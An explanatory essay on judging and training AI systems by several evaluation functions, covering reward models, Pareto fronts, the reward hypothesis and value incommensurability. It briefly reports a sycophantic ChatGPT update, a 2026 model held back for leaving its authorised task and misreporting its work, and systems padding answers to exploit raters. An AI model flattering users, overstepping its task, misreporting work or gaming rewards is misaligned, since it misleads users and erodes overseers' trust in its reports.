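# Judging and training AI systems by several evaluation functions instead of one metric

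## What it means to judge an AI system by several criteria

Multi-criteria evaluation of an AI system means scoring its behaviour separately on several *criteria*, such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, instead of giving it one overall score. An *evaluation function* is a rule that scores behaviour on one criterion. It can be a simple word count, a doctor's mark out of ten, a set of software tests, or the output of another AI model.

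Nearly everyone agrees that a chat assistant should be both helpful and safe, but people disagree about how to use separate scores for the two. A developer can add the scores up and train the system to raise the total, set a minimum for each, or keep them separate for somebody to weigh. The same scores can lead to quite different systems, depending on that choice.

### Where a score steers a system

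Evaluation functions affect what a system does at three points: during training, when it chooses an action or answer, and when its developer decides whether to release it.

The training method that matters most here is *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over time:

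$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment determines the states, the actions and their consequences, but a designer must supply the reward, often from only a loose description of the goal. If the designer leaves something out of $R$, training does not reward the agent for doing it.

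Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a *reward model*, a model that learns from human judgments to score another model's outputs. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry objective, in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scored answer. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means about 73%. Because only the gaps matter, adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons exactly as well, so a score of 6 means nothing by itself. A comparison also doesn't record why the person chose one answer. Someone who picks a careful answer over a breezy one may care about accuracy, caution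 or tone. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning a separate reward model from each stream of feedback, argues that a single learned reward can conflate such criteria.

A reward model is also useful after training. The system writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This is a milder use of a score than training because it doesn't change the system itself. An evaluation function that is good enough for choosing answers may not be good enough for training. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning often beat those that score only the whole answer when the job is to pick among answers, but the advantage is less clear in training, where a system may learn to exploit the noisier step-by-step scores.

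Third, a company can use several criteria to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model went through at the time: tests of mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on checks by staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. A failed safety test could block a launch, while measures of deception and of hallucination (confident invention) were used mostly to track progress. There was no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In April 2025 the company relied on good scores from its other tests and released a sycophantic update, although some testers had said that the model felt slightly off. It withdrew the update within days.

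### Three answers to a medical question

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of those tablets less effective, so a good answer includes a warning. Here are three possible answers with invented marks out of ten.

| Answer | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
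| Full: explains the interaction and the warning signs | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Short: one sentence, correct as far as it goes, no warning | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Vague: three paragraphs that amount to "ask your doctor" | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A *vector reward* is a list of scores, one per criterion, which the developer keeps separate. The full answer's vector reward is (9, 8, 3). A *scalar reward* is a single number that training pushes the system to increase, such as the 20 in the last column. A scalar is mathematically a vector with one entry, as Peter Vamplew and others noted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), their reply to the claim that scalar reward suffices.

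An *aggregation rule* turns the list of scores into a single score, ranking or decision. Different authors call it a commensurating function, a utility function or, where the scores belong to different people, a welfare function. The last column uses the simplest rule, a sum with equal weights, which gives the full answer and the short answer the same total. A system trained on that total gets the same reward for either answer.

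The short answer reaches 20 by *compensation*, because its 10 for brevity makes up for its 2 for caution. Compensation is sometimes harmless. For example, most people would accept a slightly long answer if it was very accurate. But a developer may think that brevity should not make up for a missing warning about a drug interaction, and can prevent this with a rule such as rejecting any answer that scores below 5 for caution.

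Some comparisons need no such decision. The full answer is as cautious as the vague one and better on the other two criteria, so it scores higher under any positive weights. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no available alternative is better on one criterion and at least as good on the rest. The vague answer is not Pareto-optimal, but the full and short answers are. Together they make up the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto-optimal options. Which of the two scores higher depends on the weights. The full answer leads 28 to 22 if caution counts double, and the short answer leads 30 to 23 if brevity does.

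Pareto-optimality is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. The short answer is Pareto-optimal even though it scores only 2 for caution. If we added a fourth answer, short but with a brief warning, that scored 8, 6 and 9, nearly everyone would choose it over the short one. The short one would still be on the front because it scores one point higher for brevity. Fronts tend to contain many such options. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the set of Pareto-optimal models may be quite large, and that a user with a particular purpose may want an aggregation rule to rank them.

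### Adding the scores up, or keeping them apart

A developer can use ten criteria and still train on one number. In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a simulated figure learns to walk. Its designers reward it for staying upright and moving forward and penalize it for effort, but the figure receives only the total of these three scores. Yu and colleagues give this as their example of a hand-made reward. ChatGPT's training in 2025 was similar but on a larger scale. OpenAI took account of whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour and popular with users, and it wrote that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shaped the result. A company can therefore say that it trains its model on many criteria without saying what happens when they conflict.

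A single overall judgment also involves a trade-off between criteria, even if nobody has chosen weights. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers often settle by accident, through the mix of training data or people's vague preferences for one answer over another. They accept combining scores, but ask that anyone who does so state the rule and publish every score for every model, so that others can propose a different trade-off from the same figures.

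The scores can also stay separate during training. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a vector of scores instead of a single number. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the designers know the rule for combining the scores and it will not change, the agent can learn the one policy that is best under that rule. If they do not know the rule, expect it to change, or cannot put it into a formula, the agent learns a set of policies, each best under a different trade-off, and one is chosen when the system is in use. The people affected may make that choice themselves. In one experiment that they cite, the agent watches a human user after every action. When it detects displeasure, it apologizes, revises its estimate of what the user wants, and switches to another policy from its set without retraining.

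*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines multi-objective alignment as training against a vector of independent reward signals to approximate the Pareto front, whereas ordinary training aims at one fixed solution. Whether a developer needs the whole front depends on the criteria. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) studies language models with an adjustable balance between two objectives and examines when one setting can satisfy both, which would make the adjustment unnecessary.

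The result can depend on whether scores are combined before or after they are added up over time. Suppose a delivery robot's scores for speed and safety are (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday. A rule that counts only the lower score gives 0 for each day, but 10 when applied to the two-day totals of (10, 10). A plain sum would give 20 either way. Vamplew and colleagues apply the rule to the accumulated totals, which is sensible for time or fuel. It is less obviously right for accidents, since being careful on Tuesday does not undo an accident on Monday.

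A drawback of keeping scores separate is that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few criteria. Most of the work that Vamplew and colleagues survey uses two to four.

A developer deciding whether to release a model does not have to combine its scores into one, and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show two ways of using separate scores. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what work it had done, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). One of the gains was persistence at difficult tasks, as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported, but the company did not let it make up for the failures. Nor could OpenAI treat persistence and staying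 within the task as unrelated. In Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a line between staying in scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult.

A threshold can also trigger precautions without stopping a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability, and that the company strengthened its protections and released it. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports a critical level in cybersecurity and high levels in biology and chemistry and in the capacity to speed up AI development. An average of those levels would not show which safeguards to add.

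### Many criteria, many judges, many people

A list of scores can come from three different situations. People confuse them, probably because the same arithmetic applies to all three.

One doctor may have filled in the whole table above. The marks in a row would then differ because accuracy, caution and brevity are different qualities, not because raters disagreed.

If three doctors mark the same answer for accuracy alone and give it 9, 9 and 4, somebody has probably made a mistake, because accuracy is more or less a matter of fact. It is reasonable to take the average or the middle mark, or to ask the doctor who gave the 4 what the others missed. Adding judges helps as long as they do not all make the same error, but it does not add a criterion, so even twenty marks for accuracy would not measure how cautious the answer is.

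Two patients can accept every figure in the table and still prefer different answers. One has weak kidneys and counts caution double, so the full answer wins by 28 to 22. The other is in a hurry and counts brevity double, so the short answer wins by 30 to 23. Neither is mistaken, and asking more patients would not change that. Averaging their totals gives the short answer 26 and the full answer 25.5, which is nearly a tie even though each patient has a clear preference.

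Sorensen and colleagues similarly object that the usual training on human feedback is based on the assumption that a model should fit the average preference, and so treats variation among people as noise. In the example, this would mean treating the patients as if they were the doctors. They propose one kind of benchmark for several objectives and another for a "jury" of people, in which a welfare function combines the jurors' separate scores.

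Vector rewards can represent either situation. Vamplew and colleagues show how to give each person one entry in the vector. They also sketch a fuller arrangement in which the entries are criteria, each person has a utility function over them, and a further rule combines those utilities across people. In 2024 they knew of no existing system that worked this way. A person could object to the first aggregation step because it misrepresents their own priorities, or to the second because of the weight it gives those priorities against everyone else's.

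### The questions and the evidence

If a single number can represent the goal, the remaining task is to find that number, and separate scores are at most a convenience. Otherwise, the scores can't be combined into one number that represents the goal, however carefully the weights are chosen.

A practical worry is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing a measured score so far that what it was meant to measure gets worse. For example, people who rate answers tend to favour long ones, so a system can raise its score by padding. Sorensen and colleagues expect several objectives to reduce the problem. That is plausible, since a padded answer loses marks for brevity, but a system might also learn to exploit several flawed scores at once, and we need evidence to tell which happens and when.

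The scores also have to be combined by some rule, and every candidate rule involves a trade-off. Someone has to choose the rule, the criteria and the minimum scores, which raises the questions of who may challenge the result and whether they can see enough of the separate scores to do so.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theorems establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a real system meets them. Philosophical arguments concern whether values such as liberty and safety share a scale. Economic models describe how people or firms respond when someone rewards only part of what they do. In controlled experiments, researchers train or test systems that differ in one chosen respect, such as the number of reward signals, and compare the outcomes. Observational studies cover feeds, chat assistants and release decisions in real use, where many things change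 at once. Case reports follow a single disputed system in detail. Public consultations collect the criteria that people affected by a system would choose.

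## When a single number can represent a goal

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that one reward can capture whatever a designer wants. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, made this assumption explicit in 2004. His *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of one number that an agent receives over time.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what a goal must be like for the claim to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories, because an agent rarely controls exactly what happens. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions,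 or axioms.

### The five axioms

*Completeness* requires judging, for every pair of options, either that one is better or that they are equally good. A developer who calls the full and the short ibuprofen answers equally good meets this requirement, but one who thinks nobody can weigh a missing warning against a saved minute does not. Some philosophers argue that it is reasonable to leave such pairs unranked.

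*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Suppose a developer compares answers in pairs and prefers whichever wins on more criteria, and three answers have the scores P = (3, 2, 1), Q = (2, 1, 3) and R = (1, 3, 2). P beats Q on two criteria, and likewise Q beats R and R beats P. No single score can reproduce these preferences, because P would have to score higher than itself.

*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome must not change which one is preferred. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Some ordinary safety rules violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most useful policy whose average safety score is at least zero. Policy D scores 0 for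 safety and 1 for usefulness. Policy E scores −2 and 5, so the rule excludes it and D wins. Suppose the developer then mixes each policy half and half with an idle policy that scores 4 for safety and 0 for usefulness. D's mixture averages 2 and 0.5, and E's averages 1 and 2.5. Both mixtures are safe enough, and E's wins because it is more useful. A fixed penalty for each unsafe act would respect independence, but enough usefulness could then outweigh the penalty.

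*Continuity* requires that if someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate, there are some odds at which they like a gamble between an apple and chocolate just as much as a banana for certain.

*Temporal indifference* restricts how the difference in value between two histories can change when the same step is added before both. The difference may stay the same or shrink by a factor that depends only on the added step, but it may not reverse. The goal of warning a user about ibuprofen exactly once violates this, because a warning is better than silence at the start of a conversation but worse once the user has been warned.

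### From whole histories to single steps

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are the axioms of a classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences that satisfy them have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number, and the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes. This already yields a reward of sorts. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, the reward for that step can be the change in utility:

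$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, computing a single reward may require a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Temporal indifference removes the need for the record. If preferences satisfy it too, the utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

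$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The reward $r(t)$ now depends only on the step, which makes it a *Markov reward*. The discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. If a step earns 2, the rest of the history is worth 10 and the discount is 0.9, the whole history is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$. The preferences determine the discount as well as the reward, so a designer who picks a discount factor for convenience may be changing the goal.

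If a goal violates only temporal indifference, it is fairly easy to fix by adding memory to the assistant's observations. For example, if the observations record that the assistant has already warned the user, a Markov reward can penalize a second warning. Extra memory does not help with violations of the other four axioms. Temporal indifference probably matters less for chat assistants than for robots, because a reward model that scores a whole answer can read all of it.

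### Why lexical priority breaks continuity

Under *lexical priority*, a lower-ranked criterion counts only when all higher-ranked ones are tied. Suppose a developer ranks safety above usefulness and scores three policies as (safety, usefulness): A = (1, 10), B = (1, 5) and C = (0, 100). A beats B because they are equally safe and A is more useful. B beats C because it is safer.

Continuity requires a gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. Let $p$ be the probability of A. The gamble's expected safety is $p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$. If $p$ is below 1, even by a billionth, the gamble is less safe than B, so the rule ranks it below B however useful C is. If $p$ equals 1, the gamble is simply A, which ranks above B. No value of $p$ makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent the rule.

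A weighted sum can reproduce lexical priority when outcomes are certain. If safety counts 200 times as much as usefulness, A scores 210, B 205 and C 100, which is the right order. But under uncertainty, a gamble between A and C has a higher expected score than a certain B whenever the chance of C is below about 4.5%, because A is more useful than B. Raising the weight on safety to a million lowers that threshold to about five in a million, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

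This doesn't clearly count against the sum. A strictly lexical agent would give up any amount of usefulness to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and usefulness would hardly ever affect its choices, since two policies rarely have exactly equal expected safety. Few people live like that. Most accept the small risk of crossing a road to buy milk. A developer may still want the lexical rule for a short list of catastrophes, and preferences that violate continuity can still be represented mathematically. Bowling and colleagues cite a 1953 RAND report in which Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

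### Which combinations fit into one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule that combines the expected totals of several rewards. They prove that this is possible only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce lexical priority, maximizing the lowest total, counting how many minimums a policy meets, or maximizing one total subject to a minimum on another, except in trivial cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

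Their result resembles a theorem in welfare economics by John Harsanyi. He showed that if each person's preferences and the group's preferences have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Some of these failures are more fundamental than others. Suppose the delivery robot from the last section can spend a week being fast and reckless, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or slow and careful, which scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. It tosses a coin to choose. A rule that takes the lower score in each possible week and then averages gives the coin toss 0, because the lower score is 0 either way. A rule that averages each score first and then takes the lower average gives it 5, because speed and safety both average 5.

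| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Single reward that can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the totals | None | Markov reward |
| Lower total in each history, then averaged | Temporal indifference | Reward that depends on the history |
| Lower of the two average totals | Independence | None |
| Lexical priority on average totals | Continuity | None |

Under Skalse and Abate's strict test, a reward fails if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even two terrible ones. A weaker test would only require the reward to make one chosen policy the best, and some reward can do that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They reject the weaker test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. That is a fair reason to consider more than the best policy, but it hardly requires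 a perfect ranking. They leave open how much worse a system would do if a developer trained it on the nearest scalar approximation, which is what a developer would most want to know.

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of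 the three plans.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine such objectives consistently, then proposes a fix in which the agent stores one extra number per objective, a weight that shrinks at that objective's own discount rate. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. Under this fix, the first day's preferences govern all later days, which is awkward if the preferences change or the later days belong to other people. Pitis therefore also suggests letting the old weights fade gradually.

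A Markov reward can also fail to express a task that involves no conflict between criteria. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. In a smaller version, two rooms each have a red and a blue button, and the agent should press a different color in each room. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both best, then both buttons must be equally good in both rooms, which makes red-then-red best as well. The agent needs to remember what it pressed, and adding a second criterion is not the obvious remedy.

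Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. The share of sets without a matching reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method for finding a reward where one exists, but it requires knowing the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

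Skalse and Abate find a similar problem with telling a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. A designer can write a reward for this in one known building by listing every spot from which the robot can get back, but the list will be wrong in another building. This limitation matters for safety, where avoiding irreversible steps is a natural criterion.

### The dispute over *Reward is enough*

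*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that an agent maximizing even a simple reward in a rich enough world will develop perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities because it needs them. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. This conjecture is different from the reward hypothesis, although Sutton co-wrote the paper. The paper also says in passing that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, which it says a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would also solve.

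*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and eleven others, replies that weighted sums cannot reach every good compromise, because where the Pareto front curves inward, some Pareto-optimal options lose under every set of weights. This objection is sound for weighted sums, the only method of combining objectives that Silver and colleagues mention, but it doesn't rule out other scalars, such as the lower of two totals. Skalse and Abate's theorem does rule those out, but only for Markov rewards, and Silver and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the whole history. A reward of that kind could also give an ordinary agent a standard aversion to risk, such as preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can do this if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

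Another argument in the reply is that goals can change. If a delivery company decides that punctuality matters less than fuel, a robot with a set of policies can switch to another policy, but a robot trained on a single total has to learn again. This is a practical advantage, but it hardly shows that a scalar can't represent the goal, since one number may describe the goal perfectly well at any given moment. A scalar agent could also observe the price of fuel and learn how its reward depends on it, if the price varied during training. Separate scores help only if the new goal involves criteria that somebody had already chosen to score.

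The argument from animals is weaker. Vamplew and his co-authors argue that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's repair shows that a difference in time scale does not prove this, because one extra number per objective can restore consistency. Vamplew and his co-authors also report that a region at the front of the brain may hold something like a common currency for value, with exchange rates that change as the animal gets hungry or thirsty. A scalar that depends on the state of the body would behave the same way.

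Both sides can cite evolution. *Scalar reward is not enough* grants that natural selection optimizes for one thing, reproductive fitness, and that it produced animals with many separate drives. Silver and colleagues could take this as support, since one objective was enough to produce the others. The paper replies that a designer who can specify several objectives directly has no reason to wait for an agent to develop them. I think that is good engineering advice, but as a reply it concedes much of Silver and colleagues' theoretical point.

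### A vector put through a formula

Vamplew and his co-authors also reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. But an agent with a vector still has to choose one action, which usually means combining the entries. In 2021, a commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, raised the resulting objection. If the agent computes a list of values $V$ and puts it through a formula $S$, isn't this ordinary single-objective learning with the objective $S(V)$?

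One of the authors replied that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it selects an action, so the scalar plays no part in the learning. The author added that the name was a matter of semantics, which seems right. The timing can change what the agent does, as the robot's coin toss showed, but a fixed formula still gives each action one number. Another reply mentioned lexical ordering, in which the agent compares the lists directly without adding anything up. This is a real exception, but it is unwieldy with many objectives, so the reply suggested just two ranked groups, alignment above performance, with trade-offs allowed inside each.

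The commenter had a better answer, which accepted the mathematical point but defended the vector because a person can inspect $V$ and can change $S$ while the system is running. The commenter compared this to the brain, where a plan that involves eating gains value when a person is hungry and loses value when they are nauseous.

Both advantages are real, but neither is automatic. A developer can log separate scores while training on their sum, so inspecting past behaviour does not require a vector reward. Inspecting a choice before the agent makes it requires separate predictions for each criterion. *Scalar reward is not enough* describes a factory system that encounters an escaped parrot and has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system has separate predictions and can detect its uncertainty about the right trade-off, it can ask a person or shut down. This helps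 only if the predictions are accurate and someone answers in time. The benefit of being able to change $S$ depends on the judgment of whoever controls it.

### What the theorems leave open about training

A representation theorem shows that a reward exists for a given set of preferences, but it doesn't provide a way to find that reward or guarantee that an agent will learn the intended behaviour from it. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences over every possible gamble are known, whereas a real developer has a limited number of human comparisons. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning a reward from people fit a scalar Markov reward to the data. If no reward of that kind can represent the people's preferences, more data will not remove the error.

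A reward also guides the agent's learning, in addition to defining the task. Abel and colleagues expressly set aside this effect on learning in their theorems. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore be equally good by the theorems' standard even if an agent learns quickly from one and hardly at all from the other. Several signals may still help, then, even when a single one could represent the goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* cites work in which splitting a reward into several related ones helped an agent learn.

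A goal that no scalar reward can represent may still be trainable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexical priority and for maximizing one reward subject to a minimum on another. They also sketch a method for any smooth rule that combines several rewards, which directly adjusts the policy to raise the score the rule gives to the rewards' expected totals.

Abel and colleagues' one training experiment is a small example of how the choice of reward affects what an agent learns. A simple learner had to cross a grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. The researchers compared the usual reward for this exercise, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with one they had computed from two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, the learner quickly matched one of these policies under the computed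 reward, but on average fell slightly short of a match under the usual one. The comparison unfairly favoured the computed reward, because somebody had already worked out what good behaviour looked like. The usual reward looked like a complete description of the task, but it favoured somewhat less cautious behaviour.

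## Values that resist a common scale

Many of the philosophers who reject completeness, the axiom that for any two options either one is better or they are equally good, are *value pluralists*. They believe in several basic values, such as liberty, knowledge and friendship, that are not all means to a single value such as pleasure. Pluralism alone does not refute completeness, because someone can believe in ten basic values and still know exactly how much of one to give up for another. The case against completeness also requires the claim that some trade-offs have no exact rate.

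### Incommensurable, incomparable or on a par

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, and *incomparable* if no comparison holds between them at all. The intellectual satisfaction of a career in philosophy and the financial security of a career in law have no common unit, so nobody can say that one is 1.18 times as great as the other. But things without a common unit can still be ranked. A lifetime achievement plainly adds more to a person's well-being than apple pie does, though no unit measures both contributions.

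Chang argues that besides better, worse and equally good, there is a fourth relation, *parity*. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes such options as different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like careers in medicine and architecture. She rejects incomparability as the explanation for hard choices because people who face them sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. Goodman (2021) restates the point in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, saying that this conclusion would make no sense if there were no basis for comparing the options.

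Authors use the term "incommensurable" differently. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, a definition that includes parity and other cases. Preferences that leave such pairs unranked are called *incomplete preferences*.

### A small improvement that settles nothing

Chang's main argument imagines a diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. If they tasted equally good, any definite improvement to the pie would put it ahead. The diner adds whipped cream, which does improve the pie, tastes both again, and still finds neither better. So the original pie and the sorbet were not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, or equally good) holds between them. Chang calls this the *small improvement argument* and cites work by Messerli and Reuter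 suggesting that people judge in this way.

The argument also works with numbers. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for comments on a poem, and a developer scores possible replies for candour and kindness. Reply X is frank and rather cold, at (6, 2). Reply Y is warm and rather evasive, at (2, 6). Reply X+ is X with one more honest remark, at (6.5, 2). The developer thinks candour should get between 0.3 and 0.7 of the total weight and kindness the rest, and regards no weight in that range as more correct than another. Call these weights *admissible*.

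| Weight on candour | X | X+ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.20 | 3.35 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 4.80 | 5.15 | 3.20 |

X+ scores higher than X under every admissible weight. Y scores higher than X when the weight on candour is below 0.5 and lower when it is above 0.5, so X and Y are unranked. The extra remark in X+ lowers that threshold only to about 0.47, so X+ and Y are also unranked.

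Even a large improvement in X's candour would not make X beat Y under every admissible weight, because the candour score would have to rise above 11 on a ten-point scale. Raising X's kindness from 2 to 4.5 would be enough.

Economists have a general model of this, a *multi-utility representation*. Instead of one utility function, the agent has a set $U$ of admissible ones, and an option is better only if they all agree:

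$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B) \text{ for every } u \in U$$

Robert Aumann published *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the version with a set of functions in 2004. The model does not require completeness, but it is still transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C.

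The model also ranks more pairs than Pareto comparison does. A reply at (3, 2) is slightly more candid than Y, so neither is Pareto-better, but Y scores higher under every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. A narrower range would rank more pairs, and a single weight would rank them all.

### Ignorance and vagueness as rival explanations

The weights in the table may form a range because of ignorance rather than parity, meaning that there is a correct weight, say 0.43, but nobody knows it. Wang calls this a minority view among philosophers. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely to be correct, the expected scores are those in the middle row of the table. X and Y then tie, and X+ beats Y by 0.25. On this view, a small improvement does break the tie, so an agent that maximizes expected value should choose X+.

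Chang replies that ignorance can't explain the dessert case, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her right now. If the whipped cream falls within her margin of error, she can add more until the improvement is beyond doubt. Chang makes the same claim about a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The stakes are higher in this example, but it supports her claim less well because a patient who chooses beforehand has to predict both pains. For choices where nobody has such authority, Chang argues that practical certainty is enough. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights not to go back, even if she doesn't strictly know it. In the same way, she can be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal. Chang grants that this gets harder as the stakes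 rise, so her argument is least secure for the most important choices.

Some of an AI developer's difficulty in choosing weights surely comes from not knowing the facts. Whether harsh comments make people stop writing poems is a factual question, and the answer might considerably narrow the range of weights. It makes sense to look for such facts before declaring the choice hard.

The other alternative is that "better overall" is vague. It may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and each admissible weight may be one way of making it precise. This fits the multi-utility model as well as parity does. Chang objects that people may settle a merely vague question by stipulation or a coin toss, whereas in a hard choice the relation between the options never makes a coin toss permissible. Her test depends on a disputed intuition. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in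 Lisbon and one in Barcelona, although the two may be unranked. A coin toss seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, but the stakes alone might explain why.

Examples like these can show that a person may leave two options unranked without contradiction, and that a system that always ranks them has then added something the person's values did not contain. But we would need data to determine how common such pairs are in an assistant's work, how wide the range of weights should be, and whether users would fare any worse with a system that used a weight of 0.5.

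### The money pump

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the assistant has drafted X+. It compares X+ with Y, finds neither better, and switches to Y. Then it compares Y with X, finds neither better, and switches to X. Its reply is now worse than its first draft under every admissible weight, by 0.15 to 0.35 points. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because a trader could charge the agent a small fee to swap X for X+ and then start again.

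An agent with circular preferences falls into such a trap because it prefers every step. Here the agent merely has no objection to the steps, so a sensible rule for unranked pairs might protect it. The simplest rule is to keep what one has. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) defends it by comparing the agent to a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. In the poem example the committee needs two members, who give candour weights of 0.7 and 0.3. (Scores change in a straight line as the weight changes, so if these two agree, members with weights in between would agree too.) Swapping X+ for Y would lower the first member's score from 5.15 to 3.20, so that member vetoes the swap. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options.

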